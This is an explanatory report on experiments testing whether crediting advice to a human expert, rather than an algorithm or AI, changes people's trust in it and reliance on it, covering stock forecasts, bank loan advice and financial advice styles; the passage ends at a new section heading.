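# How crediting a model's prediction to a human expert affects trust and reliance

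## The question and how experiments answer it

Psychologists have found that people move their own estimates further towards someone else's when they believe an expert made it. Much of the advice that once came only from people now comes from statistical models and chatbots, so researchers have asked whether people treat advice differently just because it comes from a machine. This is hard to tell from everyday life, because models and people seldom give exactly the same advice. In an experiment, researchers can keep the advice the same and change only whether they credit it to a model or a human expert.

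Suppose a model estimates that a used car will sell for 9,000 dollars. Researchers show the same figure to 200 people who are trying to guess the price themselves. A randomly chosen half read that a computer model made the estimate, and the other half read that an experienced car dealer did. If the second group thinks better of the estimate, or shifts its guesses further towards it, the cause is either the mention of the dealer or chance. The *source label* is what participants are told about who or what produced the advice, whether or not it is true.

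Thinking better of an estimate and moving towards it are different outcomes, though, and a label can change one without the other.

### Trust, intended reliance and reliance

*Trust* is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This widely used definition comes from Lee and See, and Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) adopt it in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Researchers measure trust by asking participants to mark on a scale how far they agree with a statement such as "I trust the agent".

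*Reliance* is behaviour, specifically how far a person's decision moves with the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also distinguish reliance from trust and point out that someone may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice. Trust ratings cannot reveal it, because a person who rates an adviser highly may still have caught all its mistakes.

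*Intended reliance* is a person's statement that they would follow the advice. Experiments with imaginary patients can't measure more than this, because no operation takes place. People's stated preferences about advisers can be a poor guide to how they use the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's preference for either source did not predict whether or how they used its advice.

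Trust ratings also predict reliance only loosely. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, trust in the system was related to how far the doctors moved towards its advice, but explained only 5.8% of the variation. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), some students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge but found the AI socially easier to turn to. The interviews can't show how common this pattern is, but they give a plausible reason why labelling advice as a human expert's could raise trust ratings without changing decisions.

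### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers mostly use the *judge-advisor experiment* to observe reliance. The participant, called the judge, first answers a question alone. For example, the judge might see a backpack's features and estimate its price at 40 dollars. The screen then shows advice of 60 dollars, labeled with its source. The judge can keep the first answer or change it, and in this case settles on 50 dollars. Researchers often pay a bonus for accuracy so that people have a reason to take the second answer seriously.

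The *weight on advice* is the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the judge moved:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In this example, the score is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Someone who stays at 40 scores 0, and someone who moves to 60 scores 1. Dividing by the starting distance from the advice makes it possible to compare judges who started close to it with judges who started far away.

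The formula can give scores below 0 or above 1. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative score, and one who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and ends at 62 scores 3. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, changed negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, as most researchers do. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed scores up to 5 to capture people who ended up more confident than the advice.

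The formula needs a small adjustment for multiple-choice questions, because there is no distance between answer B and answer C. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), students assigned probabilities to the options before and after receiving advice. Full agreement with the adviser means giving the advised answer a probability of 1, so 1 replaces the advice in the formula. A student who raises the advised answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.51 has moved 0.21 out of a possible 0.70, which is a weight of 0.30.

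That figure is typical of such experiments, for which Love and colleagues give 0.3 as the usual average. It is lower than it should be, because a person who gets one estimate from someone about as well informed as they are generally does best to average the two estimates. The average can also mislead, because a judge who ignores the advice 70% of the time and copies it the other 30% also averages 0.3 without ever compromising. Some researchers therefore separately report the activation rate, which is how often people change their answer at all.

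### Where the debate began

The term *algorithm aversion* comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies in which people chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. In three of the studies, the task was to predict how well past business-school students had done, and in the other two it was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. In four of the five, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's forecasts next to the true outcomes, the human's forecasts, both, or neither before they chose.

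The model consistently outperformed people, whose forecasts had 15–29% more error on the students and 90–97% more on the airlines. Yet people who had watched the model at work were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four studies that made the comparison, this held even among those who had just seen the model beat the human. In the fourth, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. This reluctance may have been because seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen nothing and 2.49 among people who had watched it err. Average confidence in their own forecasts differed much less, at 2.70 among people who had not made any and 2.47 among those who had made and seen their own errors, and this difference could have been due to chance.

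The human in that comparison was the participant in four of the studies and another, anonymous participant in the last, never an expert. The last study complicates the claim that people forgive machines less than humans, because people also lost confidence in the human after seeing that person make mistakes (3.11 against 2.79). They still bet on the model less often once they had seen it perform.

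Logg and colleagues took a different approach and got the opposite result. They gave all participants the same advice, an average of earlier participants' guesses, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph after being advised "163 pounds", which was one pound off. The average weight on advice was 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from people. The corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues called this *algorithm appreciation*. When 119 researchers read the materials of the attraction experiment, they predicted, on average, that people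 would give 14 points more weight to the human advice.

In these experiments too, the human source was usually ordinary participants, either a crowd or a single person. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose a statistical model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. A sample of 70 national-security professionals, tested on forecasts and a weight estimate, relied little on advice whether it was labeled as coming from people or from an algorithm.

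The findings of the two papers conflict less than their titles do. Dietvorst and colleagues measured what happens after people see a model make mistakes, whereas nobody in the experiments of Logg and colleagues had seen the adviser's record. Logg and colleagues also noted that people in the earlier studies who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that some forecasting experiments make people choose between sources while others let them revise an answer after advice, and that this difference might also account for opposite results. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, still call the evidence on aversion mixed.

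In this report, algorithm aversion means trusting or following a machine less than a human whose advice is no better. Algorithm appreciation means trusting or following a machine more than a human who gives the same advice.

### What lies behind the label

Researchers can pair labels with advice in four ways, and the conclusions they can draw depend on which they use.

An experiment can present a model's output under a human name. Zhang took answers that GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, had given to exam questions and credited them to an "expert" for some students and to an "AI chatbot" for others. This design comes closest to the practical question of whether people would rely more on a model's advice if they thought it came from a human expert. The advice has a real model's accuracy and mistakes, so the researcher can also see whether a label makes people follow the mistakes. But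 the writing style may reveal the source, and a student who suspects that a chatbot wrote the "expert" answers is no longer in the condition the researcher intended.

Experiments can also do the reverse and present human advice as a machine's. Vodrahalli and colleagues averaged the answers of about 50 people, altered some of them at random, and showed the result beside a small icon of a person or a computer. They told both groups that the source was 80% accurate, so a difference between the groups reflects what people expect of machines in general. The experiment does not test how people would react to real models' mistakes, which can be odder than a crowd's.

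Some researchers invent the advice and present it under both labels. Logg and colleagues describe an experiment by Promberger and Baron (2006) in which people imagined being patients and more often followed a recommendation to have an operation when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. Inventing the advice lets researchers choose whether it is right or wrong and how close it is to what most people would say. But invented advice has no track record, so there is no fact about how much weight the adviser deserved. When the whole case is imaginary, the experiment at best measures how much people intend to rely on the advice.

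In the remaining arrangement, each source gives its own real advice, so the content changes along with the label. Dietvorst and colleagues used this design, as did Logg and colleagues in an additional experiment with 671 people. In that experiment, the human adviser was one person drawn from a pool of 314, and the algorithm drew on the estimates of all 314. People gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. But 314 pooled guesses deserve more weight than one, so nobody can say how much of that gap the word "algorithm" produced. Such experiments can't isolate the effect of a label, but they can show how people respond to a real model and a real person, and whether those responses make them less accurate.

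### Which human?

Whether people seem to favour a machine's advice over a human's can depend on which human it is compared with. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments with more than 17,000 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral (for example, another participant), and 48% when it suggested good advice (for example, an expert).

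The 11-point difference in weight between a neutral adviser and a good one is nearly as large as the 12 to 16 points that separated algorithm from people in the three experiments of Logg and colleagues. Suppose an algorithm label earns a weight of 0.45. That looks like appreciation when the comparison is a peer at 0.37 but like mild aversion when it is an expert at 0.48, even though nobody's view of algorithms has changed. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the pooled figures come from many different tasks. Still, a finding that people prefer an algorithm to a fellow participant doesn't show whether they would prefer it to a radiologist.

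Similar wording can also suggest different levels of accuracy. "The average of many people's estimates" sounds more accurate than "the average person", which suggests somebody unremarkable. Bailey and colleagues count such an average among the signs of good advice. Logg and colleagues used that stronger wording in the photograph experiment and "another participant" in a later one with the same photograph. The algorithm's lead was 0.15 both times, so a weak human label does not explain the result, at least for that task.

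Expert labels make results harder to interpret. It is fairly clear how much weight one ordinary person's guess deserves, but Logg and colleagues note that there is no agreed weight for a doctor's. People who follow a doctor more than a computer may be prejudiced against computers, or they may be right to trust doctors more. Giving identical advice under both labels removes the difference in content, but it can still be reasonable to expect more from an expert.

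### Missed labels and null results

A source label can only affect people who read it. A *manipulation check* is a question that tests whether participants noticed or believed the label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an online experiment, 58.5% of the people whose text carried an AI label answered that it had come with no source. In that group, 135 people (about 35%) correctly named an AI. If a label shifted reliance by 0.12 among the 35% who noticed it and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be about 0.04.

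Dropping everyone who fails the check could skew the sample, because people who remember a label may be more careful readers than people who forget it. If one label is more memorable than the other, the two remaining groups are also no longer alike. Zhang put the check before the task and let students who got it wrong go back to the instructions until they passed. This ensures that students have seen the label, but not that they believe it.

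Many of these experiments find no statistically significant difference, even when participants read the label. This doesn't show that the label had no effect, so it is better to look at the *confidence interval*, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Among Zhang's students who received answers without a written justification, the expert label changed weight on advice by −0.027 compared with the chatbot label, with a standard error of 0.059. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from roughly −0.14 to +0.09.

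That range includes zero, so the difference is not significant. It also includes a fairly large advantage for the expert and an advantage of 0.12 for the machine, which is what Logg and colleagues found in the attraction experiment and called algorithm appreciation. The result is evidence against an effect of 0.2 in either direction but provides very little evidence about smaller ones. To show that a label makes no practical difference, a researcher has to specify which differences are too small to matter and then obtain an interval that contains only those.

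More answers from the same people may not narrow the interval much. In Zhang's study, 118 students answered 2,828 questions, but each student saw only one label. Some people take a lot of advice from anyone and others take hardly any. With about 60 people under each label, a few more who resist advice in one group can hide a modest effect or make one appear where there is none.

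## Stock forecasts and investment advice

Stock prices suit experiments on source labels. Researchers can show people a real company's price chart with the name removed, ask them to predict the price a few weeks later, and check their answers against the actual price. Because prices are also very hard to predict, participants can't easily tell good advice from bad, and the adviser's name is one of the few things they can judge it by.

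### A human expert or a statistical method

Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) reported an early direct test in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*. Participants first forecast each stock's price, both as a single figure and as a range they thought would contain it. They then saw advice in the same two forms and could adjust their answers. The advice was identical for everyone, but one group read that it came from a human expert and the other read that it came from a statistical forecasting method.

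The group told that the advice came from a statistical method discounted it much more heavily than the group told that it came from an expert. Both groups became more accurate after seeing the advice, and their ranges became more realistic, so the people who held back from the "statistical" advice probably gave up some accuracy. They had no evidence that it was worse, because participants knew nothing about either the expert or the method, as Önkal, Gönül and colleagues (2017) later pointed out in *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting*.

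But the two labels also imply different levels of skill. A "statistical forecasting method" could be anything from a simple average to an elaborate model, so some of the gap may have come from the skill implied by "expert" rather than from whether the source was a person or a machine.

In their second study, Önkal and colleagues gave each participant advice from two sources. Some participants read that both sources were human experts, some that both were statistical methods, and some that there was one of each. Those who thought both were statistical methods adjusted their forecasts as much as those who thought both were experts. Those who thought they had one of each gave much more weight to the expert's advice.

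The result for the mixed pair is easy to explain, because those participants had to decide how to divide their attention and could use the labels to do it. The lack of a penalty when both sources were statistical is harder to explain, because people in the first study also saw only one kind of source and still discounted the statistical advice. Perhaps a second forecast reassures people about a method they would otherwise doubt, but the experiment can't show this. It does show that the same label can matter a lot or not at all depending on what else is on the screen. An investor may treat a model's forecast quite differently when it appears next to an analyst's than when it appears next to another model's.

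### Status and track record

Participants in the 2009 experiment could not learn how good the advice was, though people often can in real life. Önkal and colleagues later compared the influence of an adviser's track record with that of a title. They call credibility that comes from status *presumed credibility*. For example, most people assume that a financial adviser understands shares better than a taxi driver does. *Experienced credibility* comes from having seen the adviser's earlier forecasts and how they turned out. The four experiments again used stock prices, but to study how much people believe a source, not whether the source was a human or a machine.

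The first experiment tested the effect of track record alone. In it, 107 business students in Turkey looked at charts of 12 stocks from the Istanbul exchange. One group saw very accurate forecasts (average error 2.9%) next to the true outcomes, another saw poor forecasts (average error 14.9%) next to them, and a control group saw only the outcomes. All three groups then forecast 12 new stocks, received identical advice, and could revise their answers. The researchers had generated this advice statistically and set its accuracy in advance to a middling level.

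Students who had seen the good record changed 81% of their single-figure forecasts, by an average of 4.4% of the original forecast (counting unchanged forecasts as zero). The control group changed 58%, by an average of 2.8%. Surprisingly, the group that had seen the poor record changed 80%, but by an average of only 2.9%. That is about 3.6% for each forecast they changed, compared with 4.8% in the control group. Seeing a poor record apparently made students more willing to respond to the advice but more cautious about how far they went. Looking only at the share of forecasts changed would make the poor record seem as persuasive as the good one.

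Overall, people gave more weight to advice when they saw a good record than when they saw no record, but a bad record did not reduce the weight. Low status reduced the weight compared with a control group, while high status did not increase it.

If calling someone an expert adds nothing to what people already assume about an adviser, the gap between "expert" and "statistical method" in the 2009 study may exist mostly because the "statistical method" label lowered reliance. The study had no unlabeled group to confirm this, and the finding about status comes from different experiments with different labels. Still, this possibility is a reason not to assume that a gap between two labels means the expert label raised reliance.

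In the last two experiments, participants had information about both the adviser's status and track record. Among non-experts, status tended to matter little, but only when the track record was good. Among professionals, both status and track record continued to matter. Professionals may have had reasons to think that status carries information that a dozen forecasts do not, since a short run of accurate stock forecasts can easily be luck. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so the difference between them could also have other causes.

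### Paying for a forecast

Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2024) also studied stock forecasts in *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts*, a title that seems to contradict the 2009 result. They recruited 311 students at Osaka University and randomly assigned each experimental session to one source of advice. Students forecast ten American stocks from a year of prices, stated the most they would pay for advice, and forecast the same stocks again. They later repeated the procedure with ten more stocks.

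All three sources of advice were real. The algorithm was a machine-learning program, and students read which price data it was trained on. The expert advice was the average forecast of 198 certified Japanese financial analysts, and students read at some length about what the qualification requires. The third source was the average forecast of 233 students from the same university. No group learned how accurate its source was.

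A perfect forecast earned 20 points, with one point off for every percentage point of error. To buy advice, students named the most they would pay, between 0 and 10 points. The computer then drew a random price for the advice on each stock, and students who had offered at least that much received the advice and paid the drawn price. Under this rule it is best to offer what the advice seems worth, because a higher offer doesn't change the price but can lead a student to overpay.

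| | Algorithm | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average maximum price, first ten stocks (points) | 4.92 | 4.17 | 2.99 |
| Weight on advice, first ten stocks | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Weight on advice, second ten stocks | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Average error of the advice, first ten stocks | 7.3% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Average error of the advice, second ten stocks | 5.8% | 4.7% | 5.1% |

People who bought advice relied on the algorithm and the experts about equally. For the first ten stocks, the difference was 0.02 in the experts' favour (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to +0.08). This null result is much more informative than Zhang's because it makes a gap of 0.12 in either direction unlikely.

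However, this result doesn't show that labels have no effect, because each source gave its own forecasts, whereas the 2009 study gave both groups the same forecasts for free. If the algorithm's forecasts happened to look less plausible than the analysts', for example, a preference for the word "algorithm" could have offset this. Participants also saw the forecasts only if they had offered enough money, which probably helps explain why the weights are so far above the usual 0.3, since people who pay for advice presumably want it. The analysis leaves out cases in which somebody moved away from the advice or past it, about a tenth of the total.

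The maximum prices are better evidence about the effect of the descriptions, because students first stated them before seeing any advice, so differences in the forecasts could not have affected those first prices. A price shows what people expected the advice to be worth, but does not directly measure trust or reliance. On average, students offered 0.75 points more for the algorithm than for the experts. This difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.089), so it only weakly supports the paper's title, *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts*. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues wrote instead that participants valued algorithmic advice "as much as" expert advice.

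The experiment doesn't reverse the 2009 result, but it suggests that students in 2023 and 2024 did not expect a well-described algorithm to be worth less than certified analysts, whereas Önkal and colleagues found a heavy discount. Attitudes to algorithms may have changed since then. The algorithm also came with a detailed description, the advice cost money, and the participants lived in another country, and any of these could explain the difference.

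Neither source's advice was worth buying, because students could have done as well by repeating the last stock price on the chart, which they could see for free. Buying advice on the first ten stocks lowered students' average payoff by 3.0 points per stock when it came from the algorithm, 2.1 when it came from the experts and 1.2 when it came from other students.

*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a retitled and extended version of the paper, added a second experiment with 201 people. This experiment left out the student source and varied whether people read the long description of the algorithm or the experts, or just the words "algorithm" or "human expert". The long descriptions did not raise what people would pay, and the higher price for algorithms did not reappear. Among people who read the long descriptions, the average first offer was 3.03 points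 for the algorithm and 3.75 for the experts.

This time, buyers relied more on the experts. They gave the experts' advice an average weight of 0.71 with the short description and 0.77 with the long one, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for the algorithm's, and both differences were statistically significant. Because these weights are averages over all 20 stocks, they may partly reflect what participants learned about the two sources along the way, and not only algorithm aversion. After each stock, all participants saw how far off the advice had been, whether or not they had bought it. The experiment used the same 20 price charts as the first one, in which the algorithm's forecasts had the larger average error.

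### Bank customers and loan advice

Most participants in these experiments were students with small sums at stake. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) instead studied customers of a large German savings bank. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, and the researchers tested whether they would follow an AI's advice more readily if a human banker had the final say over it.

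To produce both kinds of advice, the researchers first trained a neural network on about a million past loans. It correctly predicted whether a borrower would default 73% of the time. Then 27 of the bank's advisers judged a selection of loans, saw the AI's risk ratings, and gave their final recommendations, which matched the AI's in 70% of cases. The advisers' changes did not make the advice detectably more or less accurate.

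In the autumn of 2021, research assistants approached customers in two branches. Each customer looked at ten loans, had 100 euros to invest in each, and decided whether to do so. They then received advice and decided again. Twenty of them later won a draw that paid out one of their decisions. The analysis covers 130 customers in three groups:

- 45 read that the advice came from an AI.
- 42 read that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI.
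- 43 got the same advice as the second group but read only about the banker.

Yang and colleagues measured reliance by how often a customer's final decision matched the recommendation. This is cruder than weight on advice, because it also counts people who would have made the same choice anyway. They therefore adjusted for whether the customer's first decision already matched. After that adjustment, customers followed the banker and AI together 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI alone, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 25 points.

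That difference can't be attributed entirely to the label, because the advice also differed. The risk ratings differed for six of the ten loans, and the recommendations differed for two of those six. For the four loans with identical advice, 79% of final decisions followed the banker and AI, and 68% followed the AI alone. This 11-point gap was statistically significant, but the test overstates the certainty of the result because it treated 348 decisions as independent when only 87 customers had made them.

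The experiment also gives modest evidence, but only modest, that risk changed the effect of the label. The banker's involvement raised agreement by 21 points for loans that the adviser rated as riskier than moderate. For the others, it raised agreement by 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. The intervals around the two figures overlap considerably. Yang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people value a human's reassurance most when they feel unsure.

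Customers in the banker-and-AI group also earned more. Yang and colleagues put the increase at 45%, all of it from the riskier loans. They calculated this from the logarithms of payoffs, which gives very low payoffs a lot of influence, so the average customer didn't necessarily earn 45% more euros. The increase also depended on the quality of the advice. In both groups, seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues warn that the same extra reliance could leave people worse off where the AI is unreliable.

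Customers in the third group thought the advice was purely a banker's, although an AI had influenced it, so they come closest to showing what happens when a human gets the credit for a machine's work. They followed the advice about 5 percentage points more often than customers who knew about the AI, with an interval from about −2 to +13. Mentioning the AI may have made no difference, or it may have reduced reliance by a fair amount. The descriptions differed in more than the mention of the AI, because customers who read about the AI learned how accurate it was, whereas those who read only about the banker learned that the banker was experienced and had a financial interest in good advice.

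Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment that removed most of these complications. They gave everyone the same advice but credited it either to a banker working with AI or to AI alone. They described the two sources at similar length and told both groups that the source was right about 70% of the time. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 87. Ten of the 13 they excluded had misidentified their adviser at the end. Final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time in the banker group and 65% of the time in the AI-only group.

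Before any adjustment, this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08), and the test again did not account for each person having made ten decisions. Yang and colleagues report that the difference remained after they adjusted for people's characteristics and first decisions. They also asked people beforehand how accurate they expected each kind of adviser to be, but these expectations did not explain who followed the advice. They think the difference arose because a human's involvement makes people feel more comfortable with a decision.

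Adding a banker to the label probably raised reliance somewhat, since reliance was higher with the banker in both the bank and online experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the online figure is the better guide because the advice there was identical across groups. Neither comparison is between a human expert and a machine, because the banker's group knew an AI was involved.

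### Separating wording from label

Real advisers differ both in how they write and in what people call them. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha try to separate the effects of writing style and label in two 2026 papers, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* and *Trustworthy FinAInce*. Both papers report the same experiment, with 285 American adults and 1,140 ratings, so agreement between them is not a replication.

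Participants read about people facing financial decisions, such as whether to pay off a credit card or buy travel insurance. For each of eight situations, GPT-5.3 Instant, a language model from OpenAI, wrote advice in a neutral, analytical style. The researchers then rewrote it in the measured style of a financial planner and in the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same.

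The researchers also varied the label. One group of 100 people saw each text with the label that matched its style, which was "AI Financial Assistant", "Certified Financial Planner" or "Online Community Forum". A second group of 92 saw no labels, and a third group of 93 saw labels that didn't match. The researchers had written the planner text themselves, so even its matching label was untrue in a sense. Each person rated four pieces of advice on seven-point scales, including whether they would trust the advice in that situation and whether they would feel comfortable following it. The experiment therefore measures trust and intended reliance, but nobody made a financial decision.

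The effect of wording is clearest in the group that saw no labels. Kapadia and colleagues found that this group preferred the planner-style text to the AI-style text on eight of ten ratings. Trust was 0.28 points higher for the planner-style text, and intended reliance was 0.33 points higher. When the group later ranked all three versions of another piece of advice side by side, 48% put the planner's style first and 21% the AI's.

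This result does not fully separate the effect of style from the effect of the source. Three independent readers who saw the texts without labels recognised the intended style 92% of the time, so some participants may have guessed the intended source and reacted to that. The readers also flagged extra information that might matter in five of the eight situations, mostly in the forum-style versions, so the content was not perfectly equal.

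Kapadia and colleagues compared each label with no label, averaging over the three writing styles. The planner label made the source seem more knowledgeable, by 0.23 standard deviations, and raised intended reliance by 0.21. Its effect on trust was similar (0.18) but could have been due to chance. The AI label had no significant effect on any of the three. The planner label affected intended reliance about as much as the planner's writing style did, although the estimate of the label's effect is less certain because it compares different people.

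The planner label significantly raised intended reliance compared with no label. This doesn't show that it raised reliance more than the AI label did, even if the AI label's own effect wasn't significant. The forum label also raised intended reliance, by 0.19 standard deviations, almost as much as the planner label did. Expertise is unlikely to explain the forum label's effect. People may have been more comfortable with advice when they were told something about where it came from.

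The ratings of the AI-written texts support the same conclusion. Kapadia and colleagues report how these ratings changed, compared with no label, under a correct AI label and under a wrong label. The wrong label credited the text to the planner for some people and to the forum for others. Subtracting the change under the correct label from the change under the wrong one gives a rough estimate of what people would gain by hiding that an AI wrote the text.

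| Rating of AI-written advice (points on a seven-point scale) | AI label against no label | Wrong label against no label | Wrong label against AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's situation | +0.33 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| Overall quality | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Trust | +0.14 | +0.28 | +0.14 |
| Intended reliance | +0.23 | +0.30 | +0.07 |

Kapadia and colleagues emphasise that wrong labels made AI-written advice seem a better fit and of higher quality. Both effects are significant compared with no label. But the correct AI label raised ratings of fit by almost as much, and the remaining differences between a wrong label and the AI label are small. The differences from the AI label could be somewhat larger for the planner label alone. In a descriptive comparison, the planner label raised ratings of the AI text's fit and quality by nearly half a standard deviation, though this was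 also compared with no label.

The August paper also suggests that an AI label makes people read more critically. Participants noticed more differences between the writing styles when the advice was labeled as coming from AI than when it was labeled as coming from the planner. If this effect were reliable, the influence of style should depend on the label. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia and colleagues tested for this in the same data and found no sign of it in any of seven outcomes, including trust and intended reliance.

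## Advisers described as more or less expert

If people follow a "Certified Financial Planner" more than an AI, they may do so because the planner is an expert or because the planner is human. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, argue that expertise matters more, and that expertise explains why some researchers find algorithm aversion and others find algorithm appreciation.

A comparison of earlier experiments found that when people preferred the human, the human was usually described as a doctor, an expert or "a very well qualified person". When people preferred the machine, the human was usually another participant or a crowd of them. In an experiment on logic problems cited by Logg and colleagues, people agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a "human". Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people mostly preferred humans to machines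 for moral decisions, but not when they read that a medical system had a 95% success rate and the doctor 75%.

Those experiments also differed in their tasks and measures, so the pattern could have other causes. Hou and Jung therefore kept the task the same and changed only the advisers' names, pictures and descriptions.

### Reversing the result

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In a judge-advisor experiment, they answered every question with a number from 0 to 100. Some questions were analytical, such as how many shapes in a picture were green triangles. Others were about creativity, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another.

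Hou and Jung created the advice by taking each person's first answer and adding or subtracting a random number between 6 and 9. This kept the advice about equally close to everyone's first answer, however the adviser was described. But the advice contained no information about the right answer, so the experiments show how much an adviser's description changes people's answers but can't show whether those changes help them.

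In the first two experiments, everyone received advice from both a human and a machine, in random order:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human | "Another Mturker" (a worker on the same site) who "scored higher than most of the participants in a previous experiment" | "A group of experts" with years of experience "in art education and creativity" |
| Machine | "AI" that scored higher than most of the same participants | "An algorithm" that combined several workers' answers from a previous experiment |
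| People analysed | 47 | 36 |
| Weight on the human's advice | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Weight on the machine's advice | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Both differences were statistically significant, so changing the descriptions was enough to turn algorithm appreciation into algorithm aversion. Logg and Schlund (2024) instead attribute the conflicting findings to whether people make hypothetical or real judgments. People made real judgments in both experiments, so this can't explain the reversal here, but it could explain some of the conflict among other studies.

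Hou and Jung changed both descriptions at once, so the reversal doesn't show whether a better human or a less impressive machine would have been enough on its own. Their explanation also fits poorly with one result. The experts' experience was in art and creativity, yet people followed them significantly more than the algorithm only on the analytical questions. Hou and Jung treat this difference between tasks as unproven because it narrowly missed significance in a more cautious test (p = 0.058). If it is real, people may have been impressed by the word "experts" without thinking much about what the experts knew.

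The samples are small because Hou and Jung excluded most of the 120 people they recruited for each experiment. They dropped people who failed an attention check, gave first answers that left no room for the advice on the scale, or moved their answers far away from the advice or far past it. They set these rules in advance, after many people in a pilot study dragged the sliders at random. The results therefore describe the minority who answered carefully.

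The third experiment used six descriptions of advisers, three of humans and three of machines. Each person received advice on two analytical questions from one of the humans and on two from one of the machines. Hou and Jung recruited 408 people and analysed data from 129, or about 43 for each description.

| Description | Weight on advice | Expert power |
|---|---|---|
| A group of experts with years of experience | 0.69 | 17.2 |
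| An AI that outscored most earlier participants | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| A computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| An algorithm that combined several workers' answers | 0.51 | 15.5 |
| A person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 | 12.6 |
| A worker who outscored most earlier participants | 0.41 | 14.0 |

On average, the machines received a weight of 0.56 and the humans 0.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of human made a much larger difference. The weights for the three humans spanned a range of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the three machines.

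Hou and Jung then compared the descriptions two at a time, as if each pair had been a separate study. A study of only the AI and the worker would have found algorithm appreciation, one of the algorithm and the experts would have found aversion, and one of the AI and the experts would have found no significant difference. Hou and Jung didn't correct these tests for multiple comparisons, because a researcher with only two descriptions would have made just one comparison. When they did correct for it, the only significant differences were that participants relied more on the experts than on the worker or the random person. The evidence that calling people experts raises reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that people prefer an AI to an ordinary person.

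### What expert power explains

The last column of the table shows *expert power*, a term from research on organisations for the influence someone has because others think that person knows more or is more competent. Hou and Jung measured it by asking people how far they agreed with three statements about the adviser, each on a seven-point scale, and adding up the answers. The total is therefore a rating of the adviser, much like a trust rating.

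Hou and Jung tested whether expert power explains the effect of the descriptions with a *mediation analysis*, which splits a label's effect into the part that runs through a third variable, here expert power, and the rest. In the first experiment, expert power was 3.0 points lower for the worker than for the AI, and each additional point went with about 0.037 more weight on advice. Multiplying the two gives 0.11, nearly all of the 0.12 difference in weight between the AI and the worker. After they took expert power into account, the remaining difference was only 0.016 and could easily have been due to chance. In the second experiment, the same calculation gave 3.38 × 0.030 = 0.10, out of a difference of 0.13.

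Hou and Jung conclude that expert power "fully mediated" the effect. Their explanation would have been weakened if people had rated the AI and the worker as equally competent, but the analysis can't prove that perceived expertise caused people to follow the advice. The researchers controlled which label people saw, but not how much expertise people attributed to the adviser. Someone who simply liked the AI might have both rated it as competent and followed its advice.

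The order of events is also a problem, because people rated each adviser after answering that adviser's questions. Someone who had just moved a long way towards the AI's advice might have rated it as competent to justify the move. In that case reliance would have raised expert power, not the other way round, and the calculation would give the same result.

"Fully" is also a strong word for samples of 47 and 36 people, in which a modest direct effect of the label could easily go undetected. Perceived expertise may also not be the only source of influence. In both experiments, the adviser with more expert power also scored higher on having a legitimate position of authority and on having useful information, although neither fully accounted for the effect. Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) later argued in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?* that robots in positions of power can influence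 decisions more than humans do.

### An algorithm against a crowd

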